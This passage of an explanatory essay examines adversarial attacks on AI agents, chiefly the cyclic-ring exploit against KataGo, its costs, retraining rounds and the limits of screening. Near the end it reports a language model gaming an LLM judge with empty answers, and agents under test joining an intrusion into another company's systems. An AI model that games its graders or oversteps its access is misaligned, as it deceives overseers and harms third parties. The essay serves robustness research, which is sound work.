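Here $m_{i \to j}$ is the subtotal that stone $i$ sends to its neighbour $j$, $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties that stone $i$ adds, $N(i)$ is the set of stones connected to $i$, and $t$ counts the steps. The subtotal sent to $j$ leaves out what $j$ just sent to $i$, so that $j$ doesn't immediately get its own subtotal back. All subtotals start at zero, and a stone's estimate for the group is its own liberties plus all the subtotals it receives from its neighbours.

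In a line of 11 stones with four liberties in total, every stone has the correct count of four after ten steps, and further steps do not change it. If a twelfth stone with no liberties of its own joins the two ends into a ring, the group still has four liberties, but the subtotals no longer stop at the ends. After 24 steps, each subtotal has gone round the ring twice and reached eight. A stone that combines the subtotals from both directions has a count of 16 or 17, which keeps growing, so a group that the opponent can capture in four moves looks very safe.

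The network could avoid this by recording which liberties it had already counted, but that takes more of its capacity. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a network of connections without recording the places it has visited. Such code is shorter, and it works until the connections form a loop. Large rings are so rare that training would do little to correct the faulty rule. Tiny rings don't cause the problem, because a few layers can process the whole shape at once.

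If Wu is right, KataGo's rule is wrong in general but gives the right answer on almost all of its training data. To exploit it, the opponent has to create a rare shape, which is distributional shift, but most rare shapes would do no harm because the rule handles them correctly. This would explain why the hand-written programs' strange moves never caused the failure that a single closed ring causes.

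Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this is qualitatively what happens, but said he had no explicit evidence or confirmation. The activation study fits his account loosely. A subtotal needs many layers to travel round a large ring, so the error should appear late in the network. But later layers combine information from a wider area regardless of what the network is calculating, so many other errors would also appear late.

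KataGo, however, receives liberty counts as part of its input. Wang and colleagues say this helps with an older weakness, in which Go programs occasionally missed that a very large group was about to be captured. The network therefore has less need to count current liberties itself, and the faulty total might instead concern eyes, or the liberties a group will have after several more moves. Counting one eye twice would be especially harmful, because a group with two eyes is permanently safe.

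*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, raises the question of whether a liberty-counting mechanism can explain the attack. A commenter recommended looking at eyes first, because a network only has to count them up to two, which should be easier to detect in its activations. In the earlier discussion, a researcher who had worked on Leela Zero's network wrote that one group had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting.

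Participants in the same discussion considered whether convolution is to blame. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions, and all three badly misjudged rings. All three use convolution, but they also all learned by self-play, which is known to leave players exploitable in some games. One participant argued that both causes could operate together. If a convolutional network cannot represent rings in general, it might learn to treat rings in the top left corner as dangerous, and an adversary would then build one in the top right. Further training could keep moving the weakness around the board without removing it.

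Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer, which doesn't depend on passing information between neighbouring points, would do better. Tseng and colleagues later trained one, and it also lost to cyclic attacks. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, although convolution could still be how it arises in KataGo. A transformer might produce a similar faulty count in a different way.

### Looking for a plan in the adversary

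Wang and colleagues report the cyclic-adversary's estimates of its chances of winning, but they studied only KataGo's activations. Gleave and colleagues also recorded only the robot victims' activations. If the adversary plans its trap, its network should contain some trace of the plan.

Research on the puzzle game Sokoban suggests what that trace would look like. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays well although its designers gave it neither a search procedure nor a model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

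They first trained probes on the agent's activations. For each square, a probe predicted either whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, or whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Each probe was a linear classifier with 160 parameters that used only the activations for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the puzzle itself, so the agent's network had already computed much of what the agent would later do.

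Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from both ends, and sometimes saw the agent replace a blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a puzzle, the decoded routes became more accurate, as expected if the agent was still planning.

The agent might have held this information without using it, so Bush and colleagues changed it. A probe for direction $k$ has a list of weights $w_k$, which they added to the activations $g$ for a chosen square:

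$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They used puzzles with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They altered its activations to indicate that it would never use the short route and would start along the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the puzzle by walking the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, and by pushing a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent respectively, though they varied a great deal between vectors.

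In the first 50 million steps of training, the agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time around the time probes could decode its routes well. But Sokoban is much simpler than Go, since it has no opponent and every move has a predictable result. Bush and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of agents learn to plan in other settings.

The same method could test whether the cyclic-adversary plans ahead. In the game that Pelrine analysed, it placed its decoy about 170 moves before the capture was certain, much further ahead than a search of 600 positions can reach. Any plan it had then must have been in its network. Researchers could train a probe on the adversary's activations at that point to predict where the ring would later form. The probe would have to do better than one trained only on the stones on the board, since the decoy itself indicates the likely place.

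Finding a forecast of the capture in the adversary's network would not show that the adversary uses it to choose moves. Like KataGo, the adversary was trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, and it may have learned the forecast only for that task. The decisive test would be to alter the activations so that they indicate a ring in another corner. If the adversary then started preparing a ring there, the forecast would be guiding its play.

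An experimenter could use a probe to look for predictions of the runner's next steps in the fallen robot's network, then alter those predictions to see whether the robot changes its pose. If the robot only holds a harmful posture, its pose should stay the same.

Finding no plan would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have tested for the wrong thing. An adversary can also carry out a tactic without planning it, as the lookup table does in the four-turn trap.

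## Whether further training removes the weakness

If KataGo loses to the cyclic attack only because large rings are unfamiliar, training on rings should remove the weakness, even for rings that differ a little from those in its training. If KataGo has no general way of recognising when a ring is in danger, training may fix only its handling of the particular rings it has seen.

A new adversary's success is a poor measure of how broadly further training protects a victim. Suppose 1,000 variants of a trap defeat a victim, and the victim trains on 50 of them. If it learns to counter only those 50, the other 950 still work. If the training carries over to 90 per cent of the others, only 95 still work, so a variant chosen at random wins 9.5 per cent of the time instead of 95. But an adversary that can search for a working variant will win every game in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers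 need to know how hard the search was, or test the victim on variants not selected for beating it.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

A program that learns by self-play trains only on positions that arise in games between two copies of itself. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates rings as safe. The copy that owns a ring does not defend it, and the opposing copy, which uses the same network, does not attack it, so training has little chance to correct the mistake.

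Timbers and colleagues point out that self-play agents have met only a particular distribution of play. Another player can take them outside it with valid moves, either on purpose or by playing badly. KataGo's developer, David Wu, already compensates for this to some extent. According to Tseng and colleagues, 14 per cent of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, such as a notoriously complicated opening.

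### Whether strong players outgrow cycles

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gave a reason to expect these gaps to matter less as programs improved. It proposed that the games people enjoy share a structure. If all the strategies for a game are stacked by general strength, and each level is as wide as the number of strategies there that beat one another in cycles, the stack is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and wide in the middle. It narrows again towards perfect play, where results depend mostly on skill and little on style.

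They prove that the bulge exists by letting players use their early moves to identify themselves. If each player can send $n$ bits of information before the result is settled, then about $2^n$ strategies can exchange identity numbers, look up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. Any table will do, including one in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In Go, each player can place stones on 180 points of its own half of the board in any order, which conveys

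$$\log_2(180!) > 1{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible person would play these strategies. They resemble the imaginary near-perfect player that resigns whenever it recognises a particular opponent.

The narrow top is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues supported with experiments. For most games, they built about 1,000 agents by varying how far two standard search programs looked ahead and changing the random seed. They then found an equilibrium among all the agents, removed the agents it used, and repeated this with the rest. The removed groups were largest at middling strength and small near the top. Their Go board was only 3 by 3, but *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same pattern for full-sized chess, using games played on the website Lichess in 2020. Cycles were most common at middle ratings and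 became rarer towards the highest.

If the hypothesis holds, strong programs need less variety in training. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A program above the widest layer is guaranteed to keep improving if it trains against a population at least as large as its layer. The layers shrink as the program climbs, so it eventually needs only a handful of opponents, and then only one copy of itself.

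The Go results do not fit this simple form. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic-adversary, and the cyclic-adversary beats KataGo. Every cycle has to lie within one layer, so a single layer would have to contain both a superhuman program and one that plays like a novice. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games do not divide so neatly into layers. In their more general theorem, a stronger group beats a weaker one only as a whole, so one member of the stronger group can still lose to a very weak opponent.

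The theorems therefore still hold, but they don't support the practical inference. A program can beat every ordinary opponent and still be very vulnerable to an unusual one. The board-game experiments could hardly have shown this, because none of the sampled agents had trained to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues did warn that a learning algorithm may find very weak strategies that happen to beat its current opponents, and that this could be a bigger problem for programs than for people.

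Further training can even make a program more vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues trained two Go programs from scratch and tested each at many stages against the original cyclic-adversary. The programs lost to it more often as they became stronger.

Earlier evidence had seemed to suggest that further training removes the weakness. Timbers and colleagues could exploit early versions of chess programs trained with AlphaZero, but not later ones. KataGo is based on the same self-play method, so the successful attack on it makes it more plausible that their attack was too weak than that the later chess programs had lost their weaknesses.

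### Poker programs with two different faults

In poker, researchers had already found that a program can be very good at beating its rivals yet easy to exploit. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs from an annual competition in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The programs' designers simplify poker by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes. They then compute nearly perfect play for the simplified game and translate it back to the real one, rather than training a neural network by self-play.

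The attacker in these tests could consult the program's strategy $\sigma$, which gives the probability of each action for each hand it might hold. Whenever the program took an action $a$ in situation $s$, the attacker updated its estimate of the hidden hand $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\, \sigma(s, h, a)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\, \sigma(s, h', a)}.$$

It then chose the bet with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody would bet again. The method is crude, but the attacker plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

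Winnings are measured in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. In 2016, the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 of these units per hand. The attacker won more than 3,180 units per hand from every competition program tested. A player who folds every hand loses only 750 units per hand, so these programs would have lost less to the attacker by always folding.

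The losses have two separate causes, which closely match a missing concept and a missing experience. Against Hyperborean 2014, a program from the University of Alberta, the attacker won about 4,800 units per hand using only bet sizes from the program's own simplified game. Adding dozens of other sizes did not increase the attacker's winnings. The program loses because it treats different hands as if they were the same, and solving the simplified game more accurately would not correct this.

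Another program could tell every hand apart but had prepared only for an opponent who folds, calls, bets the size of the pot or bets everything. A perfect opponent limited to those options could win only 90 units per hand from it, but the attacker won 2,403 per hand by using other bet sizes. This weakness is almost entirely distributional shift, so preparing for more bet sizes should help, though it would not help a program that cannot tell the hands apart.

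### KataGo's own practice with rings

KataGo began training against the cyclic attack in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues report that 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent, as people playing online found other kinds of ring. After KataGo had trained for several hundred million steps, the original adversary won far less often, and eventually it stopped winning.

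A modified attack still worked against a KataGo network from May 2023, which had trained on positions with rings for five months. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against this network, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues continued training this adversary against KataGo's networks up to December 2023, and it then won 65 per cent of games against the December network. The adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because KataGo's training had left fewer variants that worked.

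They also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings by training a new adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had settled on rings. The new adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December network at 512 visits. They estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which a rule called superko forbids. While KataGo cannot recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

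This mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule currently forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would gain KataGo nothing. David Wu checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the weakness existed for some time before anyone found it. The attack is less effective when KataGo searches more deeply.

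In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the May network. It built larger, more oblong rings and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. It also beat networks from before the February change, so the added positions had not created the weakness. Because its training started from an adversary that already built rings, its success does not show whether other versions of the gift attack would still work.

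The May 2024 network is the latest one the researchers attacked. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo had just begun to release, so these win rates may not apply to later networks.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's regular training devotes few games to rings, because its main purpose is to make KataGo stronger in general. The nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues trained the victim on them much more heavily. When searching with 256 visits, each new version of the victim won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained against, and it usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds too.

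The adversaries kept up with the further training by changing the group inside the ring. In the first round it was a small living group, and in the second it was a very large one. By the seventh and eighth rounds the inner group involved ko fights, and in the ninth it was a compact diamond. An amateur can answer every version by capturing the inner group before losing the ring around it.

New adversaries also beat the old victims, even though they had not recently trained against them. The old victims were therefore already vulnerable to the new variants, and each round of training removed some weaknesses without creating the ones exploited next. This is closer to fixing many weaknesses one at a time than to learning a general rule.

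The table gives the results for every defended version of KataGo. A dash means that the comparison is not given here.

| Victim | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Rings with a fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% |
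| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New, from a version that did not yet build rings | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | New, from the original cyclic-adversary | 91% | 5% | – |

In the last two rows, the final victim plays adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. The training helped, since these adversaries almost never won once the victim searched with 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97 per cent of games at that setting against an undefended KataGo. But the ninth adversary's results show that some attacks still work against deep search, so the two new adversaries may have failed to find them.

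There is no sign that working variants had become scarce when the victim searched less. Against the final victim at 256 visits, the adversary that started without rings won more than 60 per cent of games after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had needed more computing than that to learn to beat an undefended KataGo. If the nine rounds had taught the victim most of what there is to know about rings, finding another variant should have taken more computing than before.

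This adversary was free to look for any weakness, and it still learned to attack rings. It induces the victim to connect its stones with bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect through the remaining space. Eventually the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints, and the victim defends it by filling its ring's last spare liberty, although it could have captured any of several loose stones instead.

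### Changing the network

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether a different kind of network would avoid the miscounting that David Wu had hypothesized. They trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch to any other within a single layer. The program learned by self-play, as KataGo does, and won two of three games against professionals.

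An adversary trained to beat the transformer won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again using rings. The original cyclic-adversary, which loses to amateurs and had never played the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, though a player that weak should win practically none. The adversary trained against the transformer also worked very well against a convolutional program trained in the same way, so the two designs probably share a fault.

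The transformer also lost on 13 by 13 boards, and it misjudged a ring that Tseng and colleagues set up by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Rings are shorter on small boards, so these failures are evidence against the explanation that its 16 layers were too few to follow a long chain of stones all the way round. The team does not rule out that a much deeper transformer would succeed.

Combining the two designs has given better results, though in a weaker test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained it and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on the same million games between strong human players. In a test using 24 games provided by Wang and colleagues, ResTNet lowered the attack's probability of success from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent.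 It also reduced the mean squared error in recognising rings from 2.58 to 1.07.

Both networks learned from the same games, so ResTNet's improvement cannot come from having seen more rings. The design of a network evidently affects how much it learns from the few rings it sees, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the only cause of the weakness. The convolutional network did poorly even though it had never trained by self-play, so self-play is not the only way to acquire the weakness. Games between strong humans also contain very few large rings.

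These 24 games are a fixed set, however. KataGo also learned to resist every fixed attack that its developer included in its training, and then lost to new ones. Showing that ResTNet is robust would require training a new adversary against it.

### Missing examples or a missing concept

The victims learned to resist each known attack quickly, which supports the view that their weakness comes from missing examples. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues infer that a Go program might become fully robust if it practised against a large enough collection of attacks. On this view, the obstacle is the computing time needed to find the attacks, and a faster way of producing them would remove it.

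The argument that the victims lack a concept rests on how little they learned from each attack beyond the attack itself. After nine rounds, the victim had played many games with rings, so rings in general were no longer unfamiliar, but it still misjudged a ring when the stones inside had a different shape.

But the practice may have been too uniform for the victim to learn the concept. An adversary that has found a working trap tends to build much the same one in game after game. The victim can defeat it by learning to recognise that arrangement, and its training does not reward it for working out what all rings have in common. Tseng and colleagues name two shortcomings, a lack of diversity in training and defences that do not generalise efficiently, and the first could be a cause of the second.

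The weakness therefore seems more likely to come from a missing concept than from too few rings in training, though it is unclear whether training on more varied rings would teach the concept. The robot runner is less useful for answering this question, because the adversaries that beat it after retraining tripped it instead of confusing it.

A more direct experiment would be to train KataGo on many kinds of ring at once while leaving some kinds out, such as every ring with a ko fight inside it. KataGo would then be tested on positions of the omitted kinds that had not been selected for causing errors. If it handled them nearly as well as the kinds it had practised, its earlier training lacked variety. If it needed examples of each new kind, more data of the same sort would only increase the number of kinds it can handle.

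## What attackers need, and who counts as a threat

Further training made KataGo harder to beat with rings but did not make it safe, so the practical question is who could carry out an attack. A threat model addresses this question for a particular system by specifying what the attacker wants, what access they have to the victim, how much time and computing power they have, and how skilled they are.

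Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to win at Go, can run KataGo's network on any position, and has thousands of days of processor time. The attacker has to know how to train a neural network but doesn't have to play Go well. They judge an attack by how much computation it takes as well as its win rate, because otherwise training KataGo for longer than the victim was trained would count as an attack.

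Some attackers may not want to win anything. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a particular brand of self-driving car to crash so that a competitor benefits.

### Why strength does not guarantee safety

KataGo is stronger than every human and almost every other program, but that may not make it safe from attack. The argument that it does assumes that a weaker player cannot reliably beat a stronger one, that finding a serious flaw in KataGo's play requires understanding Go better than KataGo does, and that its own training should already have removed the flaws that are easy to find.

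KataGo's winning record is real, but most of those opponents were trying to play well. If $w(o)$ is KataGo's win rate against opponent $o$, and $q(o)$ is the share of its games that it plays against that opponent, the record measures

$$\sum_o q(o)\, w(o).$$

An attacker instead looks for the opponent with the lowest $w(o)$. If a program always beats 999 opponents and always loses to one other, its average win rate is 99.9 per cent when it meets them all equally often, but its worst-case win rate is 0.

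A weaker player can reliably beat a stronger one, since the cyclic-adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. An attacker also does not have to understand Go better than KataGo. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, while according to Tseng and colleagues the adversary's has 6 blocks with 96 channels. The number of weights in such a network is roughly proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so KataGo's has nearly 50 times as many.

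The claim about easy flaws is partly right. Wang and colleagues also expected self-play to have found most of the easy exploits. As far as the team knows, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited either weakness. But a flaw that rarely comes up in good play can still take little compute to find with a direct search. Training the pass-adversary took the equivalent of about three weeks on one graphics processor.

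Tseng and colleagues tested how much searching for longer helps a strong agent against adversaries. They measured how quickly a victim's win rate rose as it searched more, first against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search and then against the adversaries. The victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies.

An agent can become harder to exploit while becoming weaker at ordinary play. After nine rounds of training against ring attacks, the hardened KataGo resisted the original cyclic-adversary but lost 66 per cent of its games to the KataGo it had started from, with both searching 4,096 positions per move.

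Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a standard based on avoidable mistakes. A system is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not do substantially better by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person gets no hindsight and has to do better consistently and on purpose. The last condition excludes beginners who save a group by accident when they capture stones needlessly. None of the Go programs in the study meets this standard, because an amateur can answer the attacks correctly almost every time.

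### What the attacks cost

The table shows how much computing the attacks took in the robot study and the two Go studies. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor. Many of the later attacks started from an already trained adversary, so the table also shows how much computing each of these attacks added.

| Victim | Attack | Total GPU-days | GPU-days added to an existing adversary | Share of the victim's training |
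|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Fallen, kneeling and other adversaries | – | – | Under 3% of time steps |
| KataGo, 2022, without search | Pass attack | 20.4 | – | 0.13% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 2,223 | – | 14%, or 10% by a later estimate |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 1,865 | About 1,700 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Rings with a fixed inner shape | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% |
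| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 3,671 | 293 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 5,114 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from a version that did not yet build rings | 1,401 | 1,237 | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from the original cyclic-adversary | 2,434 | 211 | 9% |
| Transformer | Rings | 2,632 | 409 | 467% |

The percentages are not all comparable. The figure for the robots is based on steps of experience, while the others are based on computing. The two estimates for the original cyclic attack use the same amount of computing for the attack but different amounts for how much went into KataGo. The transformer's figure is above 100 per cent because its designers had trained it for only 563 GPU-days.

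There is a reason to compare an attack's cost with the victim's. Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least computing anyone would need to train an adversary that beats the victim at a chosen rate:

$$R_p(\pi_\nu) = \min_{\pi_\alpha} \big\{\, C(\pi_\alpha) : \Pr(\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi_\nu) \ge 1 - p \,\big\}.$$

Here $C(\pi_\alpha)$ measures the resources needed to train the adversary, which may use no more computing per move than the victim. If the adversary only has to win half its games, the attacker never needs more resources than it took to train the victim, because they could repeat that training and get an evenly matched player. An attack is informative if it needs far fewer resources than that. Every successful attack gives only an upper limit on the victim's robustness, since someone may later find one that needs less.

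By this measure, KataGo's training on rings achieved little. With the victim searching 4,096 positions per move, an attacker needed at most 10 per cent of the victim's training compute to beat the undefended network more than half the time, and at most 9 per cent to beat the May 2024 network. The attack's total compute rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, but KataGo's developers had also used much more compute to train the newer network.

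An attacker who already has an earlier adversary needs much less compute. The May 2024 network took about 41,500 GPU-days to train. Starting from an earlier adversary, the attack on it took 293 additional GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the network's training compute, which ten GPUs could complete in about a month.

### Using an exploit that someone else found

People who learn a known exploit need no training computation. Since Pelrine showed this was possible, others have used the cyclic attack against several Go programs, including Sai and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert can also repeat their later attacks on the defended KataGo networks and the transformer.

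These players did not need special access either. Wang and colleagues point out that a person can learn the attack on an open program and use it against a closed one, without seeing the closed program's weights or outputs or playing many games against it. This has already happened with FineArt, a closed program that belongs to the Chinese company Tencent.

Carrying out the cyclic attack by hand still takes some skill, but a novice could simply relay the moves of a finished adversary program.

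How an exploit works affects how it spreads. A harmful posture is easy to copy exactly, but it may stop working when the developer retrains the victim. A person who understands a trap can adapt it to a different program, as Pelrine did. A threat model for a trap should therefore include people who lacked the resources to discover it themselves, and should be updated when someone publishes a new one.

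### What screening can miss

A defender who wants to refuse or closely watch dangerous opponents would miss the cyclic-adversary by screening for strength, because it plays like a novice. Screening for signs of planning would miss an opponent that wins by holding still, such as a robot in a harmful posture.

If distributional shift explains the victim's failure, screening for unusual input seems more promising. The density model that Gleave and colleagues fitted to the robots' activations could serve as an alarm, but it would have flagged the mostly harmless random opponent and some ordinary wrestlers as well as the adversary.

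False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 people, of whom 50 behave oddly but harmlessly and one behaves oddly in a way that makes the robot fall. If an alarm goes off for all 51, only about 2 per cent of its warnings are real. That may be acceptable if the robot only slows down when the alarm sounds, but not if it has to stop working.

An alarm for unusual input can also miss a trap made of ordinary moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sets up attacks on chess models that make this distinction precise. The models learn to continue a sequence of moves, and the attacker plays only legal moves, trying to make the model reply with an illegal one. One attack chooses the move $a$ that maximises

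$$\max_{b \notin W} M(b \mid \text{game so far}, a),$$

where $M$ is the probability that the model gives to its reply $b$, and $W$ is the set of legal replies. Another attack maximises $-M(a \mid \text{game so far})$, which means it plays whatever move the model considers least likely. The first attack aims at an error, while the second only leads the model into unfamiliar positions. A defender who screens for unlikely moves would notice the second attack, but the first could choose a move that the model fully expects.

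The cyclic attack is somewhere in between. Large rings are rare, so a program could look for them, but by the time a ring is complete it may be too late to save it. In the game that Pelrine analysed, the program would have had to detect the attack during the 115 moves between the start of the encirclement and KataGo's last chance to save the ring. During those moves, the board contained an unfinished ring and some white stones that looked dead.

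A defender can limit an attacker's attempts without recognising the attack. At one game an hour against a single online opponent, the cyclic-adversary's million or so training games would take 114 years. But the limit is useless if the attacker can run their own copy of the victim, as anyone can with KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest continually updating the victim while attackers are trying to learn its weaknesses, so that they no longer face a fixed opponent.

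### Bystanders as attackers

Both the robot and the Go attacks involve two players, so a defender knows which agent to watch. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* removes this assumption by using adversaries that share the victims' space but take no part in their task. These adversaries are neutral units in StarCraft II and extra cars in a driving simulator.

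The attackers could not see the victims' rewards, which developers often keep private, so they rewarded the neutral agents for damage to the victims and delays to their task. Since a neutral agent sees only part of the map or the road, the attackers trained a second network to estimate this reward from what the agent could observe.

On four StarCraft maps and a simulated highway, the victims' success rate fell from at least 95 per cent to 12 per cent or less. At a simulated intersection it fell from 72 to 28 per cent. Using more neutral agents generally made the attack more effective, though the paper notes that too many might attract attention.

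It is unclear how the neutral agents cause these failures. A car can make another car crash by confusing it or by being in its way. The paper raises a similar doubt about an earlier attack that takes control of one member of a team, because a team does much worse even if that member only acts at random. To test whether neutral agents do more than get in the way, one could compare them with untrained agents in the same positions. Blinding the victims to the neutral agents would also help, as it did with the robots, although a blinded car may crash for other reasons.

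Whatever the explanation, a screen that examines only declared opponents would miss these agents. Retraining one group of victims raised their success rate under attack from zero to 80 per cent of games, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent.

### Harm without an attacker

An opponent can also trigger a weakness by accident. Lim and Soh's robot sometimes stopped working when a simulated person loitered near a corner of the map, and a real person might do that while waiting for a bus.

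The risk of an accident depends on what triggers the weakness. For the robot described earlier, two of 100 odd postures are especially harmful. If it meets one person a day in a random odd posture, those two will make it fall about seven times a year. Chance is much less likely to trigger a trap that requires a sequence of correct replies. With two possible replies each time, random play gets 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts. Real people do not move at random, so a common habit could still trigger a trap repeatedly. Even so, accidents should be rarer when an exploit depends on a long tactic than when any of several fixed postures will do.

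This may be why years of ordinary play did not reveal the cyclic attack. For the same reason, a long record without accidents makes it unlikely that common behaviour is harmful, but gives little evidence about a trap that somebody would have to set deliberately.

A similar problem has appeared outside games, in language models that grade other models' work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how people use these judges to score answers, filter training data and check whether autonomous agents do what their operators want.

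*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which a language model earned a reward whenever a judge accepted its answer as matching a reference solution. The model stopped solving the problems and began to submit short texts with no real content, which the judge kept accepting. Nobody was trying to attack the judge, but the training had the same structure as training an adversary, with a fixed victim and a learner rewarded for whatever made the victim respond in a certain way.

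Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with this kind of text. Some almost never accepted it, while others accepted it most of the time. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, which is another reason not to infer safety from capability.

These failures do not involve a tactic, because the same fixed text works for many questions and has no later steps. Distributional shift is a plausible cause if the judges had seen few empty answers in training. A result from Zhao and colleagues supports this. They trained new judges on extra examples of answers cut off after the first sentence and marked as wrong. The new judges almost never accepted the meaningless texts in the test, even though the extra examples did not include them. This training carried over to new cases better than KataGo's training with rings did. But the main test used ten fixed texts, not new ones found by attacking the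 new judges.

A defender who uses a language model to screen other agents should test that model too. It is also a learned system, and an agent trained against it may learn what it wrongly accepts.

### How far the results from games carry over

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues think Go should be one of the easier cases to defend, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the victim is far stronger than any human. Go programs also train against opponents that are trying to win, unlike many real-world systems.

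Both views are reasonable, because Go makes some things easier for the attacker too. Anyone can download KataGo, play it millions of times and know immediately whether an attack has worked. An attacker trying to make a particular self-driving car crash might have no copy of its software and few chances to practise. The judges show that a learned system outside games can fail in a similar way, but not that every learned system has an easily found weakness. The attacker's access and number of attempts probably indicate the risk better than whether the system plays a game.

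Capable attackers are also a threat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents under test at OpenAI took part in a coordinated, multi-day intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent that can plan can also use exploits that require no planning, whether it finds them itself or reads about them. Defenders therefore still need to screen for capable and purposeful opponents, but an opponent that this screening does not flag may also be dangerous.
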